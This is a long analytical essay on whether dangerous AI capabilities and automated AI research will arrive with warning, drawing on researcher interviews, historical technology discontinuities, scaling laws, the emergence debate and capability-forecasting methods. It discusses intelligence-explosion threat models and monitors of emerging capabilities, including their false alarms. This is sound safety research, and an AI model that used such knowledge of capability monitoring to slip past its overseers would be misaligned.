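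Twenty of the 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then handles parts of research, and finally does research on its own.

They agreed much less about milestones. Among the 22 who discussed them, programming came up most often, at eight times. Demonstrations that AI can do a piece of research at all, even unreliably, came up five times. Other answers included researchers becoming ten times as productive, people losing any ability to understand how a model works, and companies deciding to stop releasing their best models. A professor suggested 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library that many AI researchers use. A company researcher was waiting for a time horizon of 40 hours, perhaps five doublings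 away. At four months a doubling, that would come in the spring of 2027.

The tenfold productivity milestone shows how hard it is to tell when such a sign has arrived. Some Anthropic staff reported a 12-fold gain, which would pass the milestone, but METR gave their answers little weight. Someone who had promised to act at a tenfold gain could defend either acting or waiting.

Some signs may also never become common knowledge because only one company's staff can see them. Of the 20 researchers with a clear view, half expected companies with AI that could do AI research to keep it for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves.

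In the interviews, company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One academic told Field and colleagues that people who raised an intelligence explosion in university circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher said that academics feared losing funding over it, whereas managers at the companies encouraged the discussion. This is some direct evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that fear of ridicule keeps people quiet, but only among academics. It also fits Grace's observation that people mainly fear criticism from their own side, so whether a worry seems foolish can depend on the community.

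Field and colleagues also asked about "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. The researchers were divided over these thresholds, which resemble the alarms Grace wants people to build. One pointed out that the more concrete a threshold is, the less it has to do with the danger it stands for. A company researcher expected AI to pass any near-term threshold people might set without much happening, which would make the threshold look silly. Five researchers clearly preferred rules requiring companies to report what their AI can do. Such reports would give everyone the same facts, but people would still have to agree on what they meant.

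### The reaction to AI's mathematics in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI solved several famous open problems in mathematics. These results are a good test of both views because computers can check the proofs, which leaves little room to argue about whether AI really did the work.

Yudkowsky was right that people would still dispute the meaning of even a spectacular and undisputed achievement. Christiano took the results as a sign that AI research could soon speed up too. Chan and Huamani's caution about tasks that a computer can grade applies most of all to mathematics. By that reasoning the new proofs matter less, much as earlier critics had said of chess, and the reasoning may be correct this time too.

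He was less right about how people would behave. Christiano gave his Toronto warning while serving on the board that oversees OpenAI, and Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. Neither waited for general agreement, and they don't seem to have feared looking foolish. Their behavior is closer to Grace's description, in which evidence accumulates, some people speak up early, and others find it easier to join them.

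Forecasts have also moved more than the comparison with a die would suggest. The expected wait to roll a 1 never changes, whereas the Metaculus estimates that Ord reports have fallen sharply. Yudkowsky did allow that, very soon before the end, signs might become so blatant that people would dare to say AGI was ten years away. If AI becomes broadly superhuman by 2028, opinion will have shifted about as late as he feared. If it takes until 2038, Ord's median for transformative AI, people will have had more than a decade to voice alarm without embarrassment, and Grace's account will have proved better.

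## Whether past technologies arrived without warning

Yudkowsky's claim that a breakthrough can surprise even the people about to make it relies on two famous cases, powered flight and the nuclear chain reaction. People remember such cases because they were surprising, so they may not be typical. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, looks more broadly for discontinuities, or jumps well above the earlier trend, in 38 measures of technological progress, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

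### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years. It divides the progress since the last record by the earlier yearly rate, then subtracts the years that passed. Suppose a measure has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new machine takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years.

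The group counted jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress and called those of at least 100 years "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend. This method misses surprises in which nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, because it measures the jump as zero.

AI Impacts found 88 jumps in 20 of the 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14:

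- the Pyramid of Djoser, around 2650 BC
- the SS Great Eastern, a giant steamship
- the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, in 1858 and 1866
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile, in 1957
- a superconductor that worked at an unusually high temperature, in 1987

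Some celebrated inventions did not produce large jumps. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short trend. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend, which fits Hanson's view that most progress comes in small steps.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve researchers draw through the earlier data. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing faster and faster, and on a curve that allows for this, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

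### What the largest jumps had in common

Most jumps were in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, rather than in how well it served its purpose. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 4.6 jumps per trend for product features and 0.7 for everything else. Sometimes nobody had tried hard to improve the feature before, perhaps for good reason. The steamship Great Eastern never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but it was inaccurate, and its purpose was to frighten Parisians.

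Other jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Planes got faster every year, but they didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The record then rose about fourfold. People could have seen signs of this jump in records of how fast and how far planes could fly, but not in records of Atlantic crossings. Grace thinks people could have predicted the later jump caused by missiles in the same way, because a missile has to be extremely fast to cross an ocean at all.

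High-temperature superconductors were harder to foresee. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, or −243°C. Researchers found a material that superconducted at about that limit in 1986, and by 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin.

A jump can also be a sign that faster progress will follow. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace describes the link between jumps and changes in rate as a quick observation that needs checking.

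### How much the sample exaggerates

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump, but AI Impacts was looking for jumps when it chose the trends. AI Impacts (2019) explains that it collected about ninety suggestions from acquaintances, social media and a public bounty, and searched Google's image results for graphs that looked abrupt. It had no formal procedure for choosing among them. The 32% is therefore a poor estimate of how often trends in general have such jumps, and AI Impacts itself treats it as something like an upper limit.

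*A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. It finds 19 with a jump, 13 with a possible jump and 18 that probably had none. Twelve of the jumps, or 24% of the sample, were big. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, about 8% of technologies have had a large robust jump. These figures depend on one person's judgement after reading mostly Wikipedia articles. Some real jumps may also fail the stricter test because records of them are poor, such as the fall in book prices after the invention of printing.

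A commenter on the post objected that smooth progress on a graph means little if only a few specialists were watching. Shipbuilders may have seen European ships grow gradually, but the Aztecs encountered the ships without having seen that growth.

### The jump in explosive power

Nuclear weapons made the clearest jump of all. A standard way to compare explosives is to ask how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of the explosive. According to Grace, this number rose from about 0.5 to about 2 in a thousand years, or two doublings of 500 years each. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. The number of doublings from 2 to 4,500 is

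log₂(4,500 ÷ 2) ≈ 11.1

At 500 years each, these would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

Nuclear weapons did not suddenly make explosive power cheaper. AI Impacts estimates that a ton of TNT cost about $10,400 in 2014 dollars, while the same explosive power from one more early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs. These estimates are rough, and the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. Still, a defence ministry that tracked only the price of explosive power would probably not have noticed anything unusual in 1945.

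AI Impacts attributes the jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons to the gap between the energy that holds atomic nuclei together and the much smaller energy in chemical bonds. Physicists had known about that gap for decades. People in the AI debate often use the nuclear pile as a model of a threshold, but the chain reaction does not explain the size of the jump.

### Powered flight

Wilbur Wright's gloomy 1901 prediction about human flight survives in at least three versions. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur's own account, in which he said that people would fly one day, but that it would "not be within our lifetime". Orville remembered his brother saying a thousand years. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* gives the forecast as fifty years, without a source. Even Wilbur's account of that summer is a memory from about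 a decade later, according to *Flying*. The number is therefore unreliable, but in all three versions he thought success was far away. The brothers flew on 17 December 1903, a little over two years after the prediction.

He was pessimistic because the 1901 glider produced less lift than the brothers had calculated, and they suspected that the published figures they had relied on were wrong. Yet the glider had set a distance record, and the engineer Octave Chanute, who was there, told them that nobody had ever done better. The brothers had evidence that they were ahead of everyone else, but they judged their progress against their goal.

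Other scientists were divided. Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution was building a flying machine for the US government, while the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in October 1903, less than two months before the Wrights flew, that the whole effort was hopeless. Newcomb objected, among other things, that a flyer who slowed down would fall.

The public had already given up hope of flight. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wrights recall great activity between 1885 and 1900, when many people thought the age of flight was near. Then one costly project after another failed, and two leading experimenters died in crashes.

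The Wright brothers' success didn't change the public's mind for years. *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown* (Kelly, 1955) describes how the brothers invited reporters to a field near Dayton in 1904. About a dozen came, but the engine malfunctioned and the plane went only about 60 feet. In October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles over the same field, in view of a public road and a railway. A Dayton editor later admitted to Kelly that passengers had come to ask why the paper ignored the flights, and explained, "We just didn't believe it."

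In 1907 the French aviation patron Ernest Archdeacon was still telling the Aero Club of France that he increasingly doubted the Wright brothers' claim to have flown, according to a note to Chanute in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*. *Scientific American* accepted the claim in May 1908, nearly four and a half years after the first flight, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and His Great White Bird* attributes the doubts to the brothers' secrecy, but Kelly rejects this explanation. Each may be right about different years, because the brothers flew openly in 1904 and 1905, then stopped until 1908 while they looked for buyers.

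### The nuclear chain reaction

Scientists knew that atoms held enormous energy long before anyone could release it in quantity. According to *The Central Role of Energy*, Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy had established by 1903 that radioactivity drew on a store of energy more than a million times larger than any known before. *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 newspaper report in Papers Past, describes both the popular hope that atoms would do everyone's work and Rutherford's doubts about it.

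In September 1933, Rutherford called hopes of power from transmuting atoms "the merest moonshine", *Nature* reported. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) points out that he was discussing a new machine that fired protons at atoms, a method that uses far more energy than it releases. He was right about that method. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* adds that he feared the energy might be released before people had learned to live in peace, so he evidently did not think it impossible.

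Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of another method, a chain reaction of neutrons. He patented the idea and arranged for the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he did not know which element would work. Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium, and physicists around the world heard the news within weeks.

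In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he built one. The story comes from Szilard, who recalled that in early 1939 Fermi spoke of a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague pressed him, put it at 10%. Nobody had yet measured whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons. Within about two months, experiments in New York and Paris showed that it probably did. Fermi revised his low estimate and was soon working on a chain reaction himself.

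By then, different groups knew very different things:

| Date | People closest to the work | Other physicists | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Szilard thinks of a chain reaction but knows no suitable element | Rutherford dismisses atomic power by the methods of the time | Newspapers report Rutherford's view |
| Spring 1939 | Fermi and Szilard find that uranium releases extra neutrons | Journals publish the main results | Newspapers discuss atomic power and bombs |
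| December 1942 | Fermi's pile in Chicago sustains a chain reaction | Some notice that American journals have stopped publishing on fission | No news of the pile |
| August 1945 | The US uses two bombs | They learn that the project succeeded | People learn that the bomb exists |

Szilard had almost 12 years of warning before Hiroshima, and physicists in general had about six and a half. After the first nuclear reactor worked, people inside the project had two years and eight months. Much of that time went into producing uranium and plutonium. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that people wrongly attribute the bomb's suddenness to the physics alone and forget this industrial work, though a reply to it disputes that reading.

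Newspaper readers could have learned in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, but they could not follow the project after that because governments hid the evidence just as it became convincing. The evidence that flight was possible, by contrast, stayed public, but people did not believe it.

### From beginner to world champion

Games show how long AI can take to cross the range of human ability. These are AI Impacts' estimates from 2020:

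| Game | Beginner level | Highest human level considered | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956 | World champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | By 1987 | World's best, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |

The dates are approximate. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses the year the program Chinook won the title, but Chinook won because the champion withdrew due to illness after six draws. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) establishes only that programs had passed beginner level by 1987. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) stops at a program that beat one strong professional, which does not make it the world's best.

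The length of the interval depends on how wide the human range is and how fast AI moves through it. In chess, Elo ratings measure both. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) begins with a program rated about 800 in 1957 and ends with one rated 2902 in 2006, when the best human player, Kasparov, was rated 2851. At that average pace of about 43 points a year, a program would take 31 years to get from an average player's 1500 to Kasparov's level, and 15 years from a professional's 2200. Someone who started preparing only when computers could beat professionals would have lost about half of the warning time.

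The pace can be much faster. AI Impacts (2020) found that image classification took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. A single system can cross the range of human ability much faster than a whole field does. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in four hours and, according to LLRX's *1500 Years Versus 4 Hours* (2025), learned more than people had in 1,500 years. AlphaZero was not the first superhuman chess program, since programs had already been better than any person for a decade, but anyone who relied on watching that one system improve would have had four hours of warning.

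Today's general models seem to be crossing the human range in years rather than decades. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* uses technical and scientific tests to place people and AI on one scale. On its fitted trend, AI passed the average person in December 2022 and experts in their own fields 29 months later, in May 2025. It projects that AI will pass the top performers after another 29 months, in October 2027. The two intervals match because top performers are as far above experts on this scale as experts are above the average person.

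These dates are uncertain because most of the human groups have only two to four results each, and the tests leave out the messier parts of real work. The strongest model in the data was GPT-5, so the projection also predates AI's mathematical results in the autumn of 2026. Even without those results, the projection has AI matching the best people on such tests less than two and a half years after it matches experts.

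### Sudden growth in world output

In Christiano's slow takeoff, world output doubles in 4*n* years before it first doubles in *n*. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) found only two apparent exceptions to this pattern in estimates of past output, both of them more sudden. Output doubled in the 1,000 years after 4000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled in the 6,000 years before 4000 BC without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years.

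The Industrial Revolution is not an exception, so a fast takeoff would be the first in about 5,000 years, which makes it look very unlikely. It would be much less surprising to someone who counts transitions instead of years, because the record contains few large changes in the growth rate, and one of the most important, the start of farming, falls within the earlier exception.

Neither exception shows whether people had warning. The estimates for this period are sparse. Output that doubles in 1,000 years grows by about 0.07% a year, or 2% in 30 years, which is too slow for anyone alive at the time to have noticed.

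### What these base rates can say about AI

AI Impacts found about one large robust jump per trend every thousand years on average. For a single measure of AI ability, that implies a chance of about 1% over the next decade. But a jump in any of several abilities could be dangerous. If 50 abilities mattered and each had an independent chance of 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one such jump within ten years would be

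1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

The abilities are not really independent, and the rate comes from a sample that favours jumps. The calculation still shows that the answer depends heavily on how many measures someone counts. *A prior for technological discontinuities* suggests a 30% chance that AI will have a large robust jump at some point, but describes this figure as an intuitive adjustment.

Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes them look small in a fast-moving field. In the comments on that post, one reader estimated that a secret project spending 10,000 times as much as the leading AI projects would be slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power. AI Impacts would not count that as a jump, because it is under ten years. In the earlier example, where a danger was 49 months away and preparation took 36, a four-year jump would leave about a month to prepare,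 and even a 14-month jump would leave too little time.

The base rates are therefore most informative about century-sized jumps and provide almost no information about jumps of one to ten years, which could be enough to eliminate the warning for AI. They also come from technologies that people developed, and according to the post, its probabilities may hold only while people do the research. At the leading AI companies, people already do a smaller share of the research than they did when the post appeared.

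## Whether an ability can be predicted before any model shows it

The history of other technologies can't rule out a jump of a few years, but AI developers may be able to predict one. They can train small, cheap models first and use them to estimate how a large one will perform. This works very well for a model's average error in predicting text, but much less well for particular abilities, which matter more for warning.

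### What scaling laws predict

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 when *p* is 50% and 0.11 when *p* is 90%. Developers track either the average loss over many tokens or the perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss.

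Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the average loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data or parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Some of the trends held over more than a ten-million-fold range. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws, and a common form is

*L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power used in training, *c* is the loss that no amount of computing removes, and *b* is negative. If *b* is −0.05, ten times as much computing cuts the removable part of the loss by 11%, and 10,000 times as much cuts it by 37%.

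OpenAI fitted this formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the fitted formula to predict the model's final loss. The prediction was very accurate, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

Small models yield a reliable scaling law only when they are trained carefully. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They found no law when they tried four combinations of training settings at each size, and they needed 256 combinations to get an accurate one. That law held for models about ten times larger, but beyond that, small errors in the data caused large errors in the forecast.

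Even a perfect forecast of the average loss reveals little about a single ability. Suppose arithmetic accounts for one token in 10,000, and a model suddenly learns it, which lowers the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss falls by 0.0002, too little to notice on a graph. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably as models grow.

### The dispute over emergence

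In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues at Google and elsewhere collected dozens of cases in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, and then scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at 10^23, about five times as much, so the threshold for one family of models was a poor guide to the threshold for another.

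The largest GPT-3 model also did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training method was the cause, and suggested trying a different design. Google's PaLM later passed the test without the new design, using about eight times as much computing. GPT-3's developers had mistaken a lack of scale for a flaw in the approach, the kind of error Yudkowsky expects experts to make.

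*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes the apparently sudden emergence of abilities to how they are scored. Of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

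"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, and what had looked like a sudden jump as models got larger became steady improvement. With more test questions, even the small models got some whole answers right. The paper also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by using a strict enough scoring rule.

Their explanation comes down to multiplication. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the tokens are independent, it gets an answer of *n* tokens entirely right with probability *p*^*n*. For ten tokens:

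| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Real tokens are not independent, but the pattern is similar. A tester who gave the weakest of these models 100 questions would have a 91% chance of seeing no correct answer, and might conclude that it couldn't do the task at all. By counting correct tokens, the tester would see that half were already right. If that share was rising steadily, the tester could work out when models would start getting whole answers right, so the jump is predictable in principle.

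The forecast has to be very precise, though, especially for long tasks. A model that gets 98.5% of steps right will finish 22% of tasks that have 100 steps, while one that gets 99.5% right will finish 61%. An error of one percentage point in the forecast for a single step therefore becomes an error of almost 40 points for the whole task.

The jump is also real for anyone who needs the whole answer. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that a person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. The same is true of harmful uses such as breaking into a network, where a program may fail because of one wrong line. Successful attacks would not gradually increase while models improved from getting half the lines right to getting nearly all of them right.

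Wei accepted that a smooth score would be very valuable if it predicted the jump, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) explains why this is hard. An athlete's jumping height improves gradually with training, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. A coach can predict success by measuring height. But for many real tasks, particularly those that need reasoning, nobody knows which smaller skills are involved, and therefore what to measure, until a model has done the task.

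### Jumps that smooth scoring does not remove

Some abilities still appear suddenly when researchers use a score that can register small gains. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models on two large sets of exam questions at different points in training. They recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct answer, which can rise by any small amount, but it began to improve only after the model's loss had fallen below a certain level. That level could serve as a warning sign for later models, but researchers learn where it is only after some model has crossed it.

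Chance also affects whether a model learns a task. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random numbers they started from. On some tasks they fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not, and the groups remained separate under a continuous score. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), summarizes the central claim of this work as being that the jump is real in each training run, but its probability changes smoothly with scale.

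This suggests that training several models of the same size could give earlier warning. Suppose one run in five learns a dangerous skill at a certain size. A company that trains one model of that size has an 80% chance of not seeing the skill, and may be surprised by the next model. If it trains ten, the chance that none of them learns the skill is only 11%. Companies can afford ten runs for small models but not for the largest.

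The timing within a run is random too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned which earlier tokens to use.

Progress looks steadier on broad tests. The survey describes a study that found no sharp jumps on any of twelve widely used benchmarks across two large collections of public models. These benchmarks mostly combine many skills, so jumps in single skills may average out, as Hanson expects them to across any broad field. A government that watched only broad scores would see steady progress but could still be surprised by a jump in one skill.

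### Ways to see further ahead

OpenAI had already come close to meeting Wei's challenge with GPT-4. Before training finished, OpenAI recorded predictions of how often the model would solve a set of Python programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing power. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the success rate, which follows a nearly straight line where the rate itself would curve. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction published as an example was very accurate, and those for most of the other groups were almost as accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

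The method works only if every small model solves every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. It can therefore predict how a weak ability will improve, but not when a new one will appear. Extrapolation would also have failed on another test that OpenAI reported, where larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Repeated attempts make weak abilities easier to detect. A model that solves a problem on average once in 1,000 tries will usually fail a single test, but it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits curves to the chance of at least one success on school mathematics problems, and treats the number of attempts as a setting researchers can adjust to make scores more predictable.

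Multiple-choice tests need a different remedy. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and other researchers traced the unpredictability of scores on these tests to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. It will get the question right if the three wrong options have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has 45%. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the model will divide its probability among the wrong options.

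Researchers can also make an ability appear in weaker models by training them on it. Snell and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), gave models a little extra training on the task they wanted to forecast. Scores still stayed flat and then rose as models got stronger, but the rise began in weaker models, and more of the extra training moved it to weaker models still. They used the size of this shift to estimate where the rise would begin without the extra training. A developer could forecast a dangerous skill this way, but would have to deliberately teach it to a small model.

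A newer method compares models from different families. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's written solution and record how well it predicts each token. A model too weak to solve a problem may still recognize the right steps in the solution. The researchers combine ten measures of prediction with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 scores.

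They tried the scores on 18 models from six families and on six hard tests of reasoning. They fitted a combination of the scores on four of the tests and used it to rank the models on the other two. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true rankings, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on ordinary web text. The method is useful when a test is too expensive or dangerous to run, but it only ranks models that already exist.

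Patel and colleagues also used saved copies from the first 80,000 training steps of one 7-billion-parameter model to predict its results on ten easier tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on. Their predictions were off by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from computing power. However, their scores gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. They have not tried the method on tasks where an AI agent uses tools on its own, which are the tasks that matter most for automating research.

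### Forecasting an ability from the component that precedes it

Examining a model's internals may give earlier warning than testing the model. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when a training run would produce induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If "Anna Schmidt" has already appeared, a model with this ability predicts "Schmidt" after the next "Anna". Earlier research had found that induction builds on a simpler component that forms first and looks back at the previous token.

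Howe trained 30 very small models on an artificial language, with the same design and settings but different random starting points. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Models that formed the simpler component earlier gained induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 means exactly the same order. The component appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of training. A rule based on the average loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

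Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and tested it on new models. The rule predicted that induction would appear within a 300-step window, and it did in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. When Howe halved the learning rate or the amount of text per step, the gap between the warning and the ability more than doubled, so a fixed number of steps would no longer have worked. The warning's timing was steadier as a proportion of the time the ability took to appear, typically 84% across 80 runs.

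Nobody has shown that this proportion holds for large models. If it did, a developer would have two weeks' warning of an ability that formed on the last day of a 90-day training run. That would be enough time for the company to pause the run and test the model, but a legislature could do very little in two weeks.

A warning sign of this kind can also be wrong. Howe trained some models that could never learn induction, for example because the text contained no repetition. In the original language, these models caused no false alarms. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful even without induction. All ten models that couldn't learn induction still formed the component, so a monitor that relied on it would have raised ten false alarms. The false alarms disappeared when the monitor also required an early sign in the model's behaviour.

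The result covers one ability, in two-layer models that Howe could train on a single graphics card. The component also came before induction in three families of public models, the largest with about a billion parameters, but those models could not be used to test how well the timing of individual runs can be predicted. For most dangerous abilities, researchers don't know of any component that comes first. Companies also train only one copy of their largest model, and they have no matching models that lack the ability, which they would need to check for false alarms.

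### Changes after pretraining

Most of these forecasts concern pretraining, but developers then train models further to follow instructions or reason through problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best score a model can reach after this further training, given the computing power used in pretraining. The researchers used about 5,000 existing and 2,000 new test results for models from 2022 to 2026. For each test, they drew a curve showing the score that about 98% of models stay below at each level of computing power.

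At 10^24 operations, the curve reaches 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions. To see whether such curves last, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The check covered only the range of computing power used for the earlier models, so it shows that the curves stay valid for a few months but doesn't show that they predict what a larger model will do.

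Mathematics was the main exception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, from the start of their data to the end, the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics test and from 15% to 52% on a broad knowledge test. Some of this gain came from pretraining, because developers now train small models on more text. But models that had only been pretrained scored far below the best attainable score in mathematics and close to it on the knowledge test, which suggests that further training accounts for much of the gain in mathematics.

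A forecast based only on pretraining would have missed that part of the gain, and AI has since solved famous open problems in the same field. Better training methods could also improve other abilities without any increase in pretraining, and a regulator who tracked only the size of pretraining runs would see no sign of the improvement.

All of these methods also need someone to name the ability in advance. OpenAI needed a set of programming problems, Patel and colleagues needed expert solutions, and Howe needed to know how induction forms. Wei and colleagues pointed out that developers do not explicitly train models for most of these tasks, and that the full range of what models can do is probably unknown. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that two models with the same training data and the same loss have the same abilities, even if nobody could have listed those abilities beforehand.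 A developer can use this to tell when a cheaper model will match an older one, but not to predict what a model with a lower loss than any before it will do, because there is no older model to compare it with.

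## Whether the advances of 2025 and 2026 were foreseen

Forecasting an ability requires naming it first, and many people did so in 2025 and 2026. They gave dates and numbers for test scores, revenues and unsolved problems, which anyone can now compare with the results. How accurate they could be depended partly on whether AI improved smoothly, because a steady trend is easier to extrapolate than a series of jumps.

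### How researchers measure the trend

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals do most of the tasks while METR times them, and a model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

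In August 2025 METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Fitting the curve to those two points gives a *b* of about 0.8 and a 26% chance that GPT-5 succeeds at an eight-hour task. But tasks of the same length can differ a lot in how hard they are for a model. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

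The time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can grade them. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed too few people from too narrow a group, and that real programming is much less tidy than these tasks.

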